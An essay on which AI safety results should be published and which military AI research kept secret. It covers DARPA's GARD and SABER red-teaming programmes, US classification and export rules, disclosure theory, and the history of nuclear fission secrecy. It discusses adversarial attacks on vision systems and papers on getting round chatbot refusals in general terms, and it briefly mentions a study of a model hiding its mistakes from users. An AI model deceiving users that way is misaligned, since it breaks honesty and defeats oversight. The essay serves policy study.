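# Open AI Safety Research and Secret Military AI Research

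## What is published, what is kept secret, and who decides

Many people who work on AI safety think findings about how to make AI systems safe should be published, and they accept that governments keep militarily useful applied work secret. Research on image classifiers, which are programs that assign labels such as "truck" or "tank" to pictures, can fall into either category. These people would publish a scientific paper on why small changes to a picture fool image classifiers in general, but would let a government withhold a military engineering report on how to fool the classifier in a specific missile, even though the mathematics in the two documents may be much the same.

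The view that AI safety research should be open and military AI research secret is a position, not a settled rule. US law, for example, treats research differently depending mostly on who paid for or owns it and whether the researchers remain free to publish it, not on whether it makes AI safer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom came close to this position in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought openness about safety measures was plausibly good both for people alive now and for future generations, and said he had heard nobody call for open-sourcing the code of autonomous weapons.

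Two programmes at DARPA, the US military's agency for advanced research, show nearly the same contrast as the paper and the missile report. One of them, GARD, released tools and data that anyone may use to test defences against attacks on machine-learning models (DARPA, 2021). In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, described such an attack as an attempt to make an AI system "behave incorrectly". According to DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception*, researchers from IBM, Google Research, the University of Chicago and elsewhere built a test platform, a toolbox for defending and evaluating models, and a dataset of adversarial patches, which are patterns that cause a vision system to misread a scene.

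The closed counterpart is SABER, a programme to build a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weak points. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the team will attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years. Researchers had publicly demonstrated by 2014 that someone who controls an AI system's input can manipulate the system, but DARPA knew of no practical demonstration in operational settings, so the programme aims to find out what happens when systems are attacked in those settings. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), participants in the test events need a security clearance, and anyone who wants to publish needs DARPA's approval beforehand.

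### Four terms

A *safety result* is a finding about how to make an AI system behave as intended, or about how and when it fails to. *Applied military research* fits a known technique to a particular weapon, sensor, target or operation. The two overlap, which causes much of the difficulty in deciding what to publish. Suppose a red team finds that a pattern on a vehicle's roof makes a particular drone lose track of the vehicle. The team has learned when an AI system fails and has also produced an attack on that drone.

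The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) defines *fundamental research*, a US policy term, as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design, production and product use, where firms and governments ordinarily restrict the results. Because applied research is included, work on making vision systems robust can be fundamental research even though it has an obvious use, but fitting a vision system to a missile is design or development. The definition depends on what scientists customarily publish, not on a list of dangerous subjects. A federal rule uses this definition and leaves fundamental research unrestricted unless the government classifies it.

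*Dual use* means usable for both civilian and military ends, or for both protective and harmful ones. Most basic AI research is dual use. Bostrom noted that such research is typically not tied to an application and, when it succeeds, yields techniques that people can use for a very wide range of tasks. The label is therefore little help in deciding whether to withhold a result.

### From open to secret

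Between a paper on a public website and a document in a safe there are several intermediate steps.

| Step | Who can read it | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone | The author | The GARD tools |
| Publication with details removed | Anyone, without the missing parts | The author, or the agency that controls the details | An open report with a classified addendum |
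| Release to vetted readers | People or organisations on an approved list | The author or developer, sometimes together with a government | Early access to a new AI model for selected organisations |
| Controlled unclassified information | People with a lawful government purpose | A government agency, where a law, regulation or policy allows it | The minimum level for SABER test events |
| Classification | People with the right security clearance | An official with authority to classify | SABER work at the Secret level |

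Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is probably the least familiar of these. It is unclassified information that the US government, or someone acting on its behalf, creates or holds and that an agency must or may protect. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), an agency can apply these controls only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits them. The regulation binds agencies directly, but binds universities and companies only through agreements such as contracts, grants and licences. It does not cover information that a private body keeps in its own systems and neither received from the government nor created for it. In June 2026 the council that writes federal purchasing rules proposed a standard CUI rule for contractors. According to Mondaq's *Proposed Rule On CUI And CUI Incident Reporting Would Create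 New Requirements* (2026), the draft excludes federally funded research at universities and laboratories that falls under the 1985 directive.

A single project can be open in some parts and closed in others. In *Clopen AI*, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) separated technical information (papers, data, source code) from strategic information (goals, forecasts, the membership of ethics boards), and proposed judging each kind of technical information separately. She thought papers and data were less dangerous to share than code, since it is hard to rebuild a working system from a paper alone. She also suggested that a developer could release the part of the code that specifies the system's goal, so that outsiders can check it, and withhold the part that makes the system good at achieving that goal.

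### How a state restricts knowledge

Classification is a government's formal marking of information as secret, with penalties for disclosure. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), a US official may classify information only if four conditions hold together:

- the official has the authority to classify;
- the government owns or controls the information, or it was the government's own product or a contractor's work for it;
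- the information belongs to one of eight categories, among them weapons systems, the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, and weapons of mass destruction;
- the official can identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably cause.

The classification level depends on the expected damage: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. If there is significant doubt, the official must leave the information unclassified. Officials may not classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security, or classify information to hide a breach of the law or spare an agency embarrassment. They may, however, classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection reveals something that the separate items do not. The condition about ownership and control matters most to outside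 researchers, because someone who works without government money, contracts or data mostly falls outside the order. However, a separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act, governs the nuclear information known as Restricted Data.

Export control law also applies to private work. It requires a licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge reach foreigners. *Deemed exports*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the main civilian regime, defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person within the United States. A professor who shows controlled source code to a foreign visiting researcher has legally exported it and may need a licence. Permanent residents and naturalised citizens do not count as foreign for this purpose. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* warns staff that similar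 treatment can apply under the separate regime for arms, and lists research laboratories, visiting researchers and technical training among the usual settings.

The civilian regime has a large exception for science. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts technology or software that comes out of fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. The exception does not cover controlled technology that goes into the research, so a laboratory that borrows a company's controlled software still has to be careful about who sees it.

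A research contract can remove the fundamental research exception if the sponsor writes in a restrictive condition and the researchers sign. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives examples of government conditions that count as national security controls: a review before publication with the right to refuse permission, limits on showing results to non-citizens, and limits on non-citizens joining the project. The work does not qualify for the exception while such a condition stands. A short review to protect a patent does not remove the exception, and neither does a general reminder that the government may classify information. According to Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion*, the lab's scientists must intend to publish and must have accepted no restrictions on publication or on who may take part.

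SABER has nearly all of these conditions. DARPA told applicants that the principal investigator should be a US citizen with a clearance, and that universities would need a plan to keep non-citizens away from the classified parts. It also expected that teams could do "a good amount" of the research between test events in unclassified settings, but the approval requirement for publication covered the whole programme, including this unclassified work. Funders can also use money to press for changes well beyond a single project. *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Pentagon told 30 universities they could lose federal money unless they reviewed their links with institutions abroad.

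Officials can also ask a scientist to delay a paper, a journal to cut a passage, or a company to show them something before release, and the recipient may refuse. A presidential order of June 2026 formalised a request of this kind. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) described a voluntary arrangement under which developers would give the government access to certain frontier models, the most capable AI models of the time, 30 days before giving them to any other organisation. The order rules out turning the arrangement into a mandatory licence. Such requests will feel less voluntary when the agency has other power over the recipient, for example because it funds the laboratory or buys from the company.

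### Company secrecy

A company can keep a safety result unpublished without any government involvement. It can treat the result as a trade secret, which is information that is worth money because competitors lack it. Companies protect trade secrets mainly through employment contracts and lawsuits. The company alone decides what to keep secret, and it can change its mind at any time. A scientist with a clearance who thinks a classified finding should be public cannot decide to release it, and neither can the scientist's employer. The 1985 White House directive mentions both motives for secrecy, describing results restricted "for proprietary or national security reasons", and an arms manufacturer may well have both for the same document.

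Under export law, a company's decision to keep research secret for commercial reasons can also bring that research under government control. Fundamental research that a company intends to publish is not subject to the civilian export regulations. If the company decides to keep the results proprietary, any technology or software of a type the regulations cover becomes subject to them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. These regulations include rules on which of the company's own foreign employees may see the work.

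### Where AI safety work falls

AI safety researchers may have reason to keep a finding, or the material behind it, secret when it would help someone build a weapon or break into a system. The clearest case is testing AI models for weapons-related knowledge. An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, and it consists of questions or tasks, a scoring method, thresholds and results. To learn whether a model can help a user make a nerve agent, an evaluator needs questions about nerve agents and the correct answers. Those answers may be more dangerous to publish than the model's score. Evaluators can publish the score and the scoring method while withholding the questions.

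Cyber evaluations raise a similar difficulty, though often only for a limited time. Many of them ask a model to find a flaw in software and exploit it. Publishing the results gives little away if the evaluators built the flawed software as an exercise, but if hospitals or power companies use the software, attackers could follow a full report until someone fixes the flaw. The June order directs US agencies to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

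Research on robustness to attack is partly open and partly secret, as the two DARPA programmes show. Developers can use the public GARD tools to test their products against simulated attacks, so the open work covers attack as well as defence. Whether work is open or secret depends more on how closely it fits a particular military system. Skills also carry over between open and secret work. SABER concerns small models that recognise objects and steer vehicles, and excludes large language models, the kind behind chatbots. When an applicant asked whether experience in attacking language models would count, DARPA answered that some of it could likely transfer.

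Much AI safety research is far removed from secret military work. Researchers study how to train a model to express uncertainty, why models flatter their users, and what the numbers inside a neural network represent. An army might want the results as much as a hospital would, since both need systems that do not present guesses as facts. But such a paper ordinarily contains no targets, weapon designs or unpatched software flaws.

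## The case for publishing safety results while withholding military work

The combined position, open safety research alongside secret military research, relies on three premises:

- Safety knowledge helps everyone, whoever uses it. If a rival's AI systems fail less often, there are fewer accidents, and some of those accidents would have harmed people outside the rival's borders.
- Military knowledge is worth most when a rival lacks it. A way to fool a missile's vision system loses much of its value once the missile's makers have read about it and changed the software.
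- People can separate the two kinds of knowledge well enough to publish one and withhold the other.

All of these have exceptions, and how common the exceptions are decides how far the position holds.

### Openness about safety and openness about code

In a 2017 paper, Bostrom gave a reason to treat different kinds of knowledge differently, although he was thinking mainly of companies and research groups racing to build very advanced AI, not of armies. He distinguished openness about source code, scientific ideas, data, safety techniques, capabilities and an organisation's goals. He expected openness about code and science to make the race closer, because developers with the same algorithms differ mainly in computing power and data.

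He argues that a close race is bad for safety, partly because it leaves the leader no time to pause. Suppose that designing and testing a way to control an advanced system takes six months after everything else works. A developer with a two-year lead has time for this, but one whose rivals are a few weeks behind would lose the lead, perhaps to someone less careful. The more rivals there are, the more likely at least one will go ahead without safeguards. A close race also rules out safety measures that reduce performance. If a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer well ahead could choose the safe one, at least until somebody found a faster method.

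This argument gives no reason to withhold the safety measures themselves. A developer who can read how others solved part of the control problem may need a shorter pause. Bostrom supported openness about safety techniques, provided it did not spill over too much into other kinds of openness. He also suggested that safety work may gain more from outside readers than capability work does. Developers soon learn when a system is less capable than they hoped, but they get less feedback on whether it is safe, so they can fool themselves about safety for longer. Outsiders do not share a project's groupthink, and they may care more about the public benefit and less about winning.

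Bostrom was nearly as positive about openness on goals. If competitors expect to gain something from a rival's success, they have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. Openness about capabilities is harder to judge. It helps governments and the public prepare, but it may also intensify the race, and Bostrom cited a simple model in which it does so even when it reveals nothing about how to build the system. This complicates the case for publishing AI evaluations, because a report that a model can find serious flaws in software is a safety result that also reveals what the model's developer has achieved.

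Bostrom called his conclusions tentative and also gave reasons for openness. Open code makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Code released long before the dangerous stage would probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness may add little risk. His argument also doesn't fully support military secrecy, because a lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to improve safety. A state that keeps its military AI secret may gain time for careful testing but use that time to field more weapons.

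### A small model of the choice

The trade-off is easier to see with numbers. The model below is an illustration with made-up values, not an estimate of anything.

One of two rival states has a new result that adds *s* to the safety of any state that has it and *m* to that state's military strength. The state with the result values its rival's safety as much as its own, since an accident in the rival's systems could harm it too. It also gives a weight *w* to its military lead, which is its own strength minus the rival's.

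If the state keeps the result secret, only its own safety improves and its lead grows by *m*, for a total value of *s* + *wm*. If it publishes, both states become safer by *s* and stronger by *m*, so the lead does not change and the total value is 2*s*. Publishing is therefore better when 2*s* is greater than *s* + *wm*, or *s* > *wm*.

Suppose *s* = 3 and *w* = 2. If *m* = 1, secrecy is worth 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 and publication is worth 6, so the state should publish. If *m* = 2, secrecy is worth 3 + 2 × 2 = 7 and publication is worth 6, so the state should keep the result secret. Only the military value differs between the two cases. The weight *w* matters as much as *m* does. A researcher who does not care about a national lead has *w* = 0 and would publish in both cases, which may explain some of the disagreements between scientists and defence ministries over the same paper.

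Now suppose the state can split the result with *m* = 2 into a general part, which has all the safety value, and a technical part, which is useful only for weapons.

| What the state publishes | Safety of both states | Weighted military lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Everything | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| The general part, with a quarter of the military value still in it | 6 | 3 | 9 |
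| The general part, with no military value in it | 6 | 4 | 10 |

An imperfect split can still be better than publishing or withholding the whole result. With these numbers, it beats complete secrecy as long as less than three-quarters of the military value leaks out with the general part. The appeal of combining open safety research with secret military research therefore depends mostly on whether people can separate the two. If they cannot, the state must again choose between publishing and withholding the whole result, comparing 7 with 6.

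The model leaves out third parties. Publication also makes allies, hospitals and companies safer, which adds to its value, but it may strengthen terrorist groups or other hostile states. Nor does the model account for outside readers finding errors, which makes a published result more reliable than the same result kept secret.

The model also leaves out independent rediscovery. If the rival would find the result anyway with probability *p*, the difference between publishing and keeping the secret shrinks from *s* − *wm* to (1 − *p*)(*s* − *wm*). This makes the decision matter less. Rediscovery does not change which option is better on its own, but it can when combined with corrections from outside readers. In the example with *m* = 2, secrecy is ahead by 1. If readers' corrections add 0.2 to each state's safety, publication gains 0.4 and secrecy is still ahead by 0.6. If the rival also has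 an 80 per cent chance of finding the result by itself, the original advantage of secrecy falls from 1 to 0.2. That is less than the 0.4 gain from corrections, so the state should publish.

### Results that improve safety and capability together

The model has separate numbers for *s* and *m*, but the same property of an AI system often produces both. AI safety researchers use the term *capability externality* for a gain in capability that is a side effect of making an AI system safer.

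A standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because questions often come in lists. To correct this, developers ask people to pick the better of two answers from the model, many times over. They train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the second model. Researchers concerned with the safety of advanced AI did much of the early work, because they wanted a way to teach a system goals that nobody could write down as a formula. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model over a hundred times larger without the training. The trained model was also more truthful and produced less toxic text. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT later that year.

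Publishing the method gave every developer a way to make a chatbot less likely to insult or mislead its users, and to turn a raw language model into a product that people would pay for. The second effect is the kind of spillover that Bostrom's condition rules out. If the method drew more companies into the race, its publication may have made the race closer and careful work harder. Defenders of publication usually argue that companies had strong commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions and would soon have found a similar method anyway. That is plausible, but nobody can check what would have happened after 2017 without the published papers.

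Making weapons more reliable causes a similar problem. An officer who does not trust a drone to tell a tank from a bus will keep it on the ground, or will want a human operator to confirm every target. A method that makes image classifiers work in bad light or against camouflage removes a reason for this caution, so an army that reads about it can use the weapon more often. The premise that safety knowledge helps everyone is then true only in a limited sense, because the people the army targets may be worse off.

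On the other hand, states have some reason to want their rivals' weapons to be reliable. A drone that mistakes an airliner for a bomber can start a war that neither side wants. Bostrom also mentions that automated weapons could reduce accidental harm to civilians. A finding that makes weapons more reliable in these ways has a high *s* and a high *m*, both from the same improvement, so an editor can't publish the safety part and cut the military part. Someone who holds the combined position has to weigh the two values in these cases.

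The difficulty does not affect all safety research equally. A study showing that a model hides its mistakes from users adds little to what the model can do, and a method for detecting such behaviour adds only somewhat more. Methods that make a system follow instructions better or work in more conditions add much more, and they are also the methods that companies and armies want most.

### Who gains from disclosure

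In 2019, the AI research community had its first large public argument about withholding a result. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but at first withheld the weights of its larger versions. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake product reviews, comments and news articles. It described its staged release as an experiment in responsible disclosure, a computer security term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. OpenAI released the full model that November. GPT-2 was very weak by the standards of 2026, but people still use many of the arguments from 2019.

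*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) shows that OpenAI's critics also borrowed arguments from computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code and dataset. The team reasoned that attackers could easily build their own version and that defenders needed something to study. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released a model, he accepted that there were dangers and argued that they made openness more important. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that partial secrecy was futile.

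Shevlane and Dafoe thought that these arguments often hold for software flaws but that nobody should assume they hold for AI. They proposed factors that determine whether a disclosure helps attackers more than defenders.

| Factor | Disclosure helps defenders more when | Disclosure helps attackers more when |
|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery | Attackers would learn it anyway, but defenders would not | Defenders already know it, but attackers do not |
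| Ability to use the finding | Using it for harm takes much more money and expertise | The publication contains everything an attacker needs |
| Transferability | Knowing the attack helps people build the defence | Knowing the defence helps people evade it |
| Effort on a solution | Many more people start working on a fix | Few people have the means to work on one |
| Existence of a solution | A superficial change removes the weakness | The weakness is fundamental to the system |
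| Spread of the solution | One organisation can update everything centrally | Many people must replace equipment or change habits |

They rejected the popular argument for publication that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasons this way, everything gets published. They suggested that researchers instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

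Publication helps groups of middling ability most, because they can apply a finding but could not have made it themselves. Weaker groups cannot use it, and the strongest can discover it on their own. Of the things a laboratory can publish, the scientific idea matters most to capable groups that had not quite reached it, the code to groups that could not rebuild it from a paper, and the weights to groups that cannot pay for the training. Krakovna's view that papers are safer to share than code therefore suits a laboratory that worries about criminals. Withholding code does much less to stop a rival great power whose laboratories can rebuild it, so a state that wants to keep its lead over such a rival has to withhold the idea. That also deprives everyone else of most of the scientific benefit.

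These factors make disclosure much safer in some fields than in others. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks and send the patch to every user over the internet, so disclosure tends to help defenders once the maker has had time to prepare. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace each building's whole master-key system. Nuclear engineering is the extreme case. Attackers would get nearly all the benefit from a published uranium centrifuge design, because it does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

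Shevlane and Dafoe placed much AI research closer to the locks than to the software, because AI can imitate people, and societies cannot easily change how people deal with each other. In 2019 criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Software that detects AI output is only a partial solution, because a public detector can help attackers improve. When the Grover team used a detector to filter articles their model had written, the ones that got through were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would.

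They reached this conclusion by argument and examples, not by measuring misuse. They considered mainly deliberate misuse and left out the general benefits of science, such as economic growth and public scrutiny of laboratories. Their conclusion also covers only AI research that people could misuse, which excludes many safety results. It does cover a paper describing a new way around a chatbot's refusals, but the case for publishing that paper depends partly on who runs the model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it for all users at once, but if the company has released the weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep the vulnerable version indefinitely.

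### What secrecy costs the state that uses it

Secrecy harms the state that keeps a secret as well as the rival that lacks it. The physicist Kantrowitz (1989) argued that over a long peacetime rivalry, the harm to the secretive state is greater. The premise that military knowledge is worth most when a rival lacks it ignores this harm. Kantrowitz did not oppose weapons research. According to Reason's *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness*, his laboratory work solved the problem of getting missile warheads through the atmosphere without burning up, and he later ran a company laboratory whose lasers contributed to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against missiles.

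Kantrowitz started from a remark by the physicist Niels Bohr that secrecy suits a dictatorship and openness suits a democracy. In *Secrecy in Science*, Edward Teller (1987), himself a leading designer of nuclear weapons, recalled Bohr saying much the same. Kantrowitz took the remark literally. He believed that although openness gives information to a state's enemies, it strengthens the state more than it helps them.

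The mechanism he had in mind was error correction. People can correct ordinary errors without embarrassing anybody, but other errors are "cherished" because powerful people have staked money or reputation on them. In open science, critics attack a cherished error at conferences and in journals, and they can win on the evidence. In a secret project, the critics must be insiders, and the dispute becomes a contest for influence, which the side with more political strength wins whether or not it is right. Secrecy does the least damage when a project takes a small, predictable step, since there are few large errors to find, and the most when the project needs real invention.

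Kantrowitz thought that secrecy also corrupts institutions over time. Officials learn that they can use it to hide waste and defeat other agencies, and others copy them when they go unpunished. The presidential order on classification then in force forbade this, as the 2009 order does, but he compared such a rule to ordering criminals not to conceal their crimes. But corruption takes years to spread through an organisation, so a new organisation that recruits people from open institutions in an emergency can keep secrets and still work well for a while. This was his explanation for the success of secret research in the Second World War.

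Kantrowitz accepted some secrecy, such as that of submarine positions, and his treatment of the missile shield is close to the position of publishing safety results while withholding military work. An attacker could confuse the shield by releasing decoys alongside real warheads. Kantrowitz would have kept the design of any actual decoy secret, because an enemy who knew it could tell the decoy from a warhead. He would have made the basic research on how to make and recognise decoys public, because otherwise nobody outside the project could judge whether the shield would work. He proposed cheap academic programmes with no connection to the classified ones, and told Reason that "the open work would outpace the classified work."

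The most direct reply is that some secret programmes succeeded. Physicists who stopped publishing on nuclear fission probably helped the Manhattan Project stay ahead of its rivals, and the US National Security Agency seems to have known about differential cryptanalysis, a code-breaking method, years before academics published it. The Manhattan Project fits Kantrowitz's exception for emergencies, since it was new and lasted only a few years. The National Security Agency fits it less easily because it had been secret for decades, and it and other long-lived secret institutions show no obvious decline between the 1950s and the 1980s. Private companies also develop many successful products in secret.

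The disagreement is about whether the harm secrecy does to a state is fixed or grows with time. A state can reasonably accept a fixed harm for as long as the secret is valuable enough, but if the harm grows, every secret programme eventually does the state more harm than good. Kantrowitz gave few examples and no data to show that the harm grows, and he admitted to Reason that he would need to know the history of secrecy better to make his case. The critics also lack good evidence, because secret agencies can hide their failures as well as their successes.

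### What happened when the United States made inventions secret

Patent records from the Second World War provide some of the missing data. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied a July 1940 law that let the US Patent Office order inventors to keep an invention secret and suspend work on their patent. Inventors who disobeyed could lose their patent rights and, from 1941, go to prison for up to two years. They could not appeal. By the end of the war the office had issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, on roughly one in 25 patent applications. At the height of the war, orders covered more than half of applications in some fields, including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Many of these technologies also had civilian uses.

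Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, and secret patents ended up with over one and a half times as many citations from later patents as typical patents of the same type and year. Comparing citation counts alone therefore would not show the effect of secrecy. Gross instead used differences in how long patents were kept secret. On 30 November 1945 the government lifted nearly all the orders at once, apart from those on nuclear work and a few others. On average, secrecy had delayed patents from 1940 and 1941 by about two and a half years, and those from 1945 hardly at all. Gross compared secret patents with non-secret ones in the same technical class and year, and then looked at how the gap between them changed from 1940 to 1945.

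For companies without war research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than secret patents from 1940, relative to non-secret patents from the same years. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy caused the difference. Gross found no detectable effect for companies with war research contracts. These contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, which may have reduced the harm, although the study does not establish this.

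The losses to later invention were mostly temporary. Patents filed three or four years after a secret invention were less likely to build on it if it had stayed secret longer, but the gap faded among later patents. Inventors lost some years of follow-up work, with little sign that the inventions were forgotten for good. The effects on companies lasted longer. Those with a high share of secret patents moved away from the affected fields, a shift that was still visible in 1960 and was strongest among small companies and those with no government customer.

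Gross also tested whether the orders kept technology hidden. He took words that first appeared in patent titles during the war and tracked their use elsewhere. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common in non-secret patents and in books than words from other new patents. Their use jumped in 1945 and stayed higher for at least a decade. The secrecy seems to have worked, at least judging by published text.

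This evidence supports the combined position's case for withholding military work, because it shows that a government can keep applied inventions out of public view for several years. The secrecy also holds back civilian inventors who would have built on those inventions. The study fits Kantrowitz's claim that secrecy can work in a short emergency, but it cannot test his claim about long rivalries, since nearly all the secrecy orders ended within about five years. It also concerns inventions that companies wanted to patent, and safety results seldom take that form. In peacetime the Patent Office has used the power much less, issuing 1,171 secrecy orders on 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015.

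## Nuclear weapons: secret designs and a shared safety lock

Nuclear physics went from open science to legal secrecy in less than ten years. In 1939 a few physicists tried to stop their colleagues from publishing on uranium, and by the summer of 1940 American journals had agreed to withhold such papers. In 1946 Congress made information about nuclear weapons secret by law. Yet in the 1960s American officials let the Soviet Union learn about a lock that stops people from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission.

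### Szilard's campaign for silence

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to worry about nuclear bombs in 1933. He imagined a chain reaction in which a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, would hit a nucleus and release two more neutrons, which would release four, and so on. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists agree to share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists were not interested. They thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the versions he then had in mind, and they suspected that he wanted the patent for money.

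At the end of 1938, the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split uranium nuclei, a process called fission. Whether fission could start a chain reaction depended on how many new neutrons each split nucleus released. The reaction would die out if the average was below one, but it might keep going if the average was well above one, even though some neutrons would escape or be absorbed without causing fission.

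When the news reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep his fission work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down something that would probably never happen, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that it would happen and taking precautions.

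On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was likely to look for the neutrons too. He warned of bombs and said he might send a cable if the Americans agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris. He mentioned his work on fission but said nothing about secrecy, so the French had good reason to expect him to publish. No cable came, and in March the French team announced in the journal *Nature* that uranium releases neutrons when it splits.

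Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing. They finished writing up their results on the day German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to abide by the majority, and he asked *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay the papers. Szilard and his friends then drew up a plan that addressed scientists' fear of losing credit. Laboratories would keep sending papers to journals to establish the date of each discovery, but the journals would not print them. Scientists would send their manuscripts privately to cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, and so did Niels Bohr, although he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion.

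Joliot-Curie refused. His team first replied that the plan came too late, because the American press had already reported similar work from Washington. This was a misunderstanding, since the Washington group had seen only the few neutrons that appear seconds after fission and cannot sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained the difference the next day, but Joliot-Curie cabled back that he wanted to publish.

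The French had better reasons than the press report. They did not believe every laboratory would keep to such a pact, particularly one promoted by two refugees with little standing at Columbia. If someone else published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also thought manuscripts circulating in four countries would soon reach Germany and the Soviet Union. Like Fermi and Bohr, they expected a bomb to be many years away, if anyone ever built one. The French had good grounds for arguing that others would publish anyway, though Shevlane and Dafoe criticised that argument. Fermi's letter had not mentioned an agreement, and Weart thinks a letter about the plan from Fermi or Bohr might have made it more plausible to the French.

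On 22 April, *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Three German physicists sent their government two separate letters, and a British physicist warned his own. *New report* (2015), in which the AI safety research organisation MIRI summarises its study of Szilard, blames the French publication for nuclear weapons programmes in several countries. Weart makes the narrower claim that it set off official research into nuclear energy in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

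### The American review committee

Scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939. American scientists mostly kept publishing. Szilard hoped that a new government committee on uranium, which first met that October, would deal with secrecy. He suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications that would have established their reputations. The committee did almost nothing about secrecy. In April 1940 an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

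Szilard had already started holding back research, beginning with his own. In February 1940 Tate (1940), the editor of *Physical Review*, acknowledged receipt of his paper on chain reactions in uranium and carbon, and Szilard asked him not to print it until further notice. He also persuaded a graduate student to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, which the United States later used in the bomb it dropped on Nagasaki. Turner had not realised he was describing the easiest route to a bomb, but he agreed to delay the paper.

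In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process that Turner had predicted. They had not seen the connection with bombs either. Scientists protested from as far away as Britain, and the protests helped another physicist, Gregory Breit, set up the control over publication that Szilard could not. Breit, who had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, wrote to journal editors asking them to send every paper on fission to a committee, whose members would read it by mail and decide whether the journal could print it. Withheld papers would be published later, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

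Breit's plan was similar to Szilard's. The main difference was that France was falling to the German army, and physicists who had called secrecy absurd a few months earlier no longer did. Breit also wrote to editors as a member of a national academy, and he needed agreement from editors in only one country, while Szilard's plan needed cooperation from four countries and one laboratory could stop it.

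Scientists' silence can reveal secret research. In June 1940 two Soviet physicists reported in *Physical Review* that uranium nuclei occasionally split by themselves. The American physicist Herbert York later wrote that the complete lack of an American response helped convince the Russians that the United States had a big secret project.

### The withheld graphite measurement

The uranium committee's work overlapped with the best-known secret of this period. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down, because slow neutrons are much more likely to split the rare kind of uranium that keeps the reaction going. The moderator must also absorb hardly any neutrons. The two practical candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare heavy form of hydrogen. Graphite was cheap and plentiful, but nobody knew whether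 it absorbed too many neutrons. According to the official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (Smyth, 1945), the committee asked in November 1939 for four tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for such measurements.

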